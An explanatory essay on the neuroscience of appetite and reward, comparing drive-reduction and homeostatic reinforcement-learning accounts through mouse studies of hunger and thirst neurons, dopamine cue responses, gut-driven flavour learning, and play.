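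AgRP neurons quieten within seconds of a hungry mouse seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite. This drop in activity doesn't fit simple drive reduction, because no need has been met yet. It does fit the anticipatory version, in which the brain responds to a meal before the meal has had any effect. Recent work has begun to trace the pathways involved. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) describes one that carries the smell of food. Kuang, Hanchate and colleagues (2026), in *Olfactory inputs to appetite neurons in the hypothalamus*, found that neurons that stimulate appetite and neurons that suppress it receive indirect input from different combinations of smell areas.

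The activity of AgRP hunger neurons drops mostly when a mouse sees food, so if that drop were the whole reward, the mouse would have little reason to eat. To find out why mice eat anyway, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, stimulated these neurons in well-fed mice with light for an hour and provided food only after switching off the light. The mice ate almost as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute of stimulation raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and delaying the food by 30 minutes reduced the effect only modestly. The neurons evidently start a process that continues after they stop firing.

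Chen and colleagues also tested whether mice would work to switch the neurons off. They would not, which confirmed an earlier finding by Betley's group. But mice that had practised with food available pressed a lever to switch the neurons on, and then ate, while mice that had practised without food hardly pressed. Stimulation was therefore not rewarding in itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that it makes food more rewarding, and that the mice had learned this.

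This behaviour is hard to reconcile with homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which an agent at its setpoint has no reason to make itself hungry before a meal. The mice acted as if they were working up an appetite to enjoy the food more. The theory could still hold if brief stimulation makes food more attractive without registering as a real rise in drive.

In another test, Chen and colleagues offered mice two flavours of calorie-free gel. They stimulated the mice's hunger neurons before giving them the less popular flavour, and after four days the mice preferred it. The gel could not have relieved any shortage of energy. The learned version can explain the change if the mice misjudged the gel's food value, as rats may misjudge saccharin.

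Mice that have eaten in a particular place while hungry may later overeat there when sated. *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning* (2018) tested whether such a place revives hunger or the expectation of reward, by comparing these mice with mice that had been hungry there but were not fed. The overeating came mainly from the association with food. No present deficit explains the overeating, so it counts against simple drive reduction, but a stored expectation of reward could explain it.

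### Thirst neurons

Thirst seems to fit Hull's account better. Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons in mice that had already drunk enough. During the stimulation, the mice licked a water spout about 508 times, while mice without stimulation licked it 3 times. Stimulating the neurons for an hour before water became available had no effect, so these neurons did not create a lasting desire to drink.

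Betley and colleagues found that mice avoid stimulation of thirst neurons. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* argues that this unpleasant signal makes mice drink, and that drinking is reinforcing because it ends the unpleasant state. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* describes another study, from Stanford University, as support for drive reduction, at least for thirst.

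These findings support a form of drive reduction in which the reward is a fall in the brain's thirst signal. They don't show that the reward comes only after the body has absorbed the water. The experiments that delivered water to the stomach are evidence against that idea, since correcting the shortage did not reinforce pecking when the animal tasted nothing.

### Dopamine responses that match the need

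Homeostatic reinforcement learning predicts that hunger should increase the value of a signal for food, but not of a signal for water. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, tested this in mice that had learned two tones. One tone meant that a nose poke into one port would deliver a food pellet, and the other that a nose poke into a second port would deliver water. Hungry mice earned the reward in 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. Thirsty mice did so in 28% of food trials and 70% of water trials.

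The dopamine neurons likewise responded more strongly to the food tone when the mice were hungry and to the water tone when they were thirsty. Yet most of the recorded neurons responded to both tones (72% in hungry mice and 62% in thirsty mice). Mamaligas and colleagues infer that hunger and thirst probably act on the signals before they reach the dopamine neurons, because making the neurons more excitable in general would strengthen their responses to both tones.

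To test whether a hunger signal was enough, the researchers used a drug to activate AgRP neurons in mice with free access to food and water. The table gives the average peak response to each tone, in standardised units.

| State of the mice | Food tone | Water tone |
|---|---|---|
| Fed | 2.40 | 1.93 |
| Deprived of food | 3.62 | 1.57 |
| Fed, with hunger neurons activated | 6.05 | 1.45 |

Activating the hunger neurons more than doubled the response to the food tone, while the change in the response to the water tone was not statistically significant. The increase after ordinary food deprivation was not significant by this measure either. Deprivation mainly raised the share of cells that responded to the food tone, from about half to 84%.

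The mice with activated hunger neurons had no energy deficit, so the brain's hunger signal was enough to strengthen the effect of the food cue. This is evidence against simple drive reduction and fits the learned version, in which a cue matters more when the animal expects food to relieve its present hunger.

But the dopamine neurons also responded to both tones in mice that had as much food and water as they wanted. Taken literally, the learned version gives food no value when the animal is already at its setpoint. The mice may have had small needs that the experimenters didn't notice, or the tones may have kept some of their value from training, when the mice were short of both. The recordings also measure the response to a cue, not the reward from eating.

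### Learning from the gut

An animal can't tell from taste alone how nourishing an unfamiliar food is, so its first estimate may be wrong. *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, by Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), shows how the animal could use signals from its gut to correct that estimate.

Mice licked two flavoured drinks. Each lick of one also sent glucose into the stomach, and each lick of the other sent water. Over six days, the mice's preference for the glucose flavour rose from 35% to 81%. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons during training, it rose only from 48% to 53%. Silencing the neurons did not make the mice eat less of foods whose calories they already knew, so it affected learning rather than appetite.

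Nutrients sent straight to the stomach released dopamine in part of the amygdala after about 48 seconds, but not in the striatum, the focus of much research on reward. The researchers imitated this signal by stimulating dopamine fibres in that part of the amygdala 20 seconds after mice tasted a calorie-free drink. The mice came to prefer the drink's flavour, but they would not work for the stimulation without a flavour. The signal apparently helps animals learn which flavour to seek without being rewarding in itself.

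This helps to explain why Holman's rats learned to prefer flavours paired with stomach feeding but rarely learned to press a bar for it. It also fits the learned version better than simple drive reduction, because the signal depends on what sensors in the gut detect. Glucose and related molecules triggered dopamine release in the amygdala, but fructose, which also supplies energy, did not.

The feedback from nutrients had to overlap with the flavour, but illness can teach an animal to avoid a food even when it begins long after the meal. In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, by Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid and 30 minutes later received an injection that made them ill. Mice that had never tasted the drink learned to avoid it, while mice that already knew it was safe did not.

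Recordings from the amygdala suggest how the brain links a flavour to illness that comes later. The new flavour activated 34% of the recorded neurons, most of which became less active after the mice stopped drinking. When the researchers later stimulated neurons that signal illness, the neurons that had responded to the flavour became active again, while those that had responded to water changed little. The flavour neurons that reacted most strongly to the illness signal also responded more strongly when the mice tasted the drink again days later.

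We could treat this, too, as a learned estimate of what food does to the body if we counted illness as a departure from some setpoint, but Zimmerman and colleagues did not identify a quantity that has such a setpoint. Grove and colleagues found that silencing dopamine neurons blocked learning about nutrients but left learning about toxins intact. Keramati and Gutkin derive reward and punishment from a single drive, but the brain seems to learn about good and bad food through at least partly separate pathways.

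### Curiosity and play

Some behaviour has no known connection with a deficit. The rhesus monkeys that worked on mechanical puzzles for hours got no food or water for it. *Visual stimulus complexity and food vs. food alone as rewards for rats* cites evidence that what rats see can influence which way they go. In one experiment it mentions, rats raised with little to look at went to food in a maze when it was in an area with a checkerboard pattern but not when it was in a plainer area. Normally raised rats went to the food in both cases.

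Young rats also play by wrestling with one another, even when they are warm and well fed. They wrestle more after a period of isolation, which might reflect a drive to play, just as animals eat more after going without food. Physiologists can measure glucose or sodium before an animal does anything, but nobody has found a comparable quantity for play. If we infer the deficit only from the fact that the rats play, we are again using the behaviour to determine what is rewarding.

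Either an evolved reward for practising useful skills or the maximum occupancy principle could explain both exploration and play. On either account, an activity can be rewarding for a reason other than reducing a present or expected deficit, even if it helps an animal meet its future needs.
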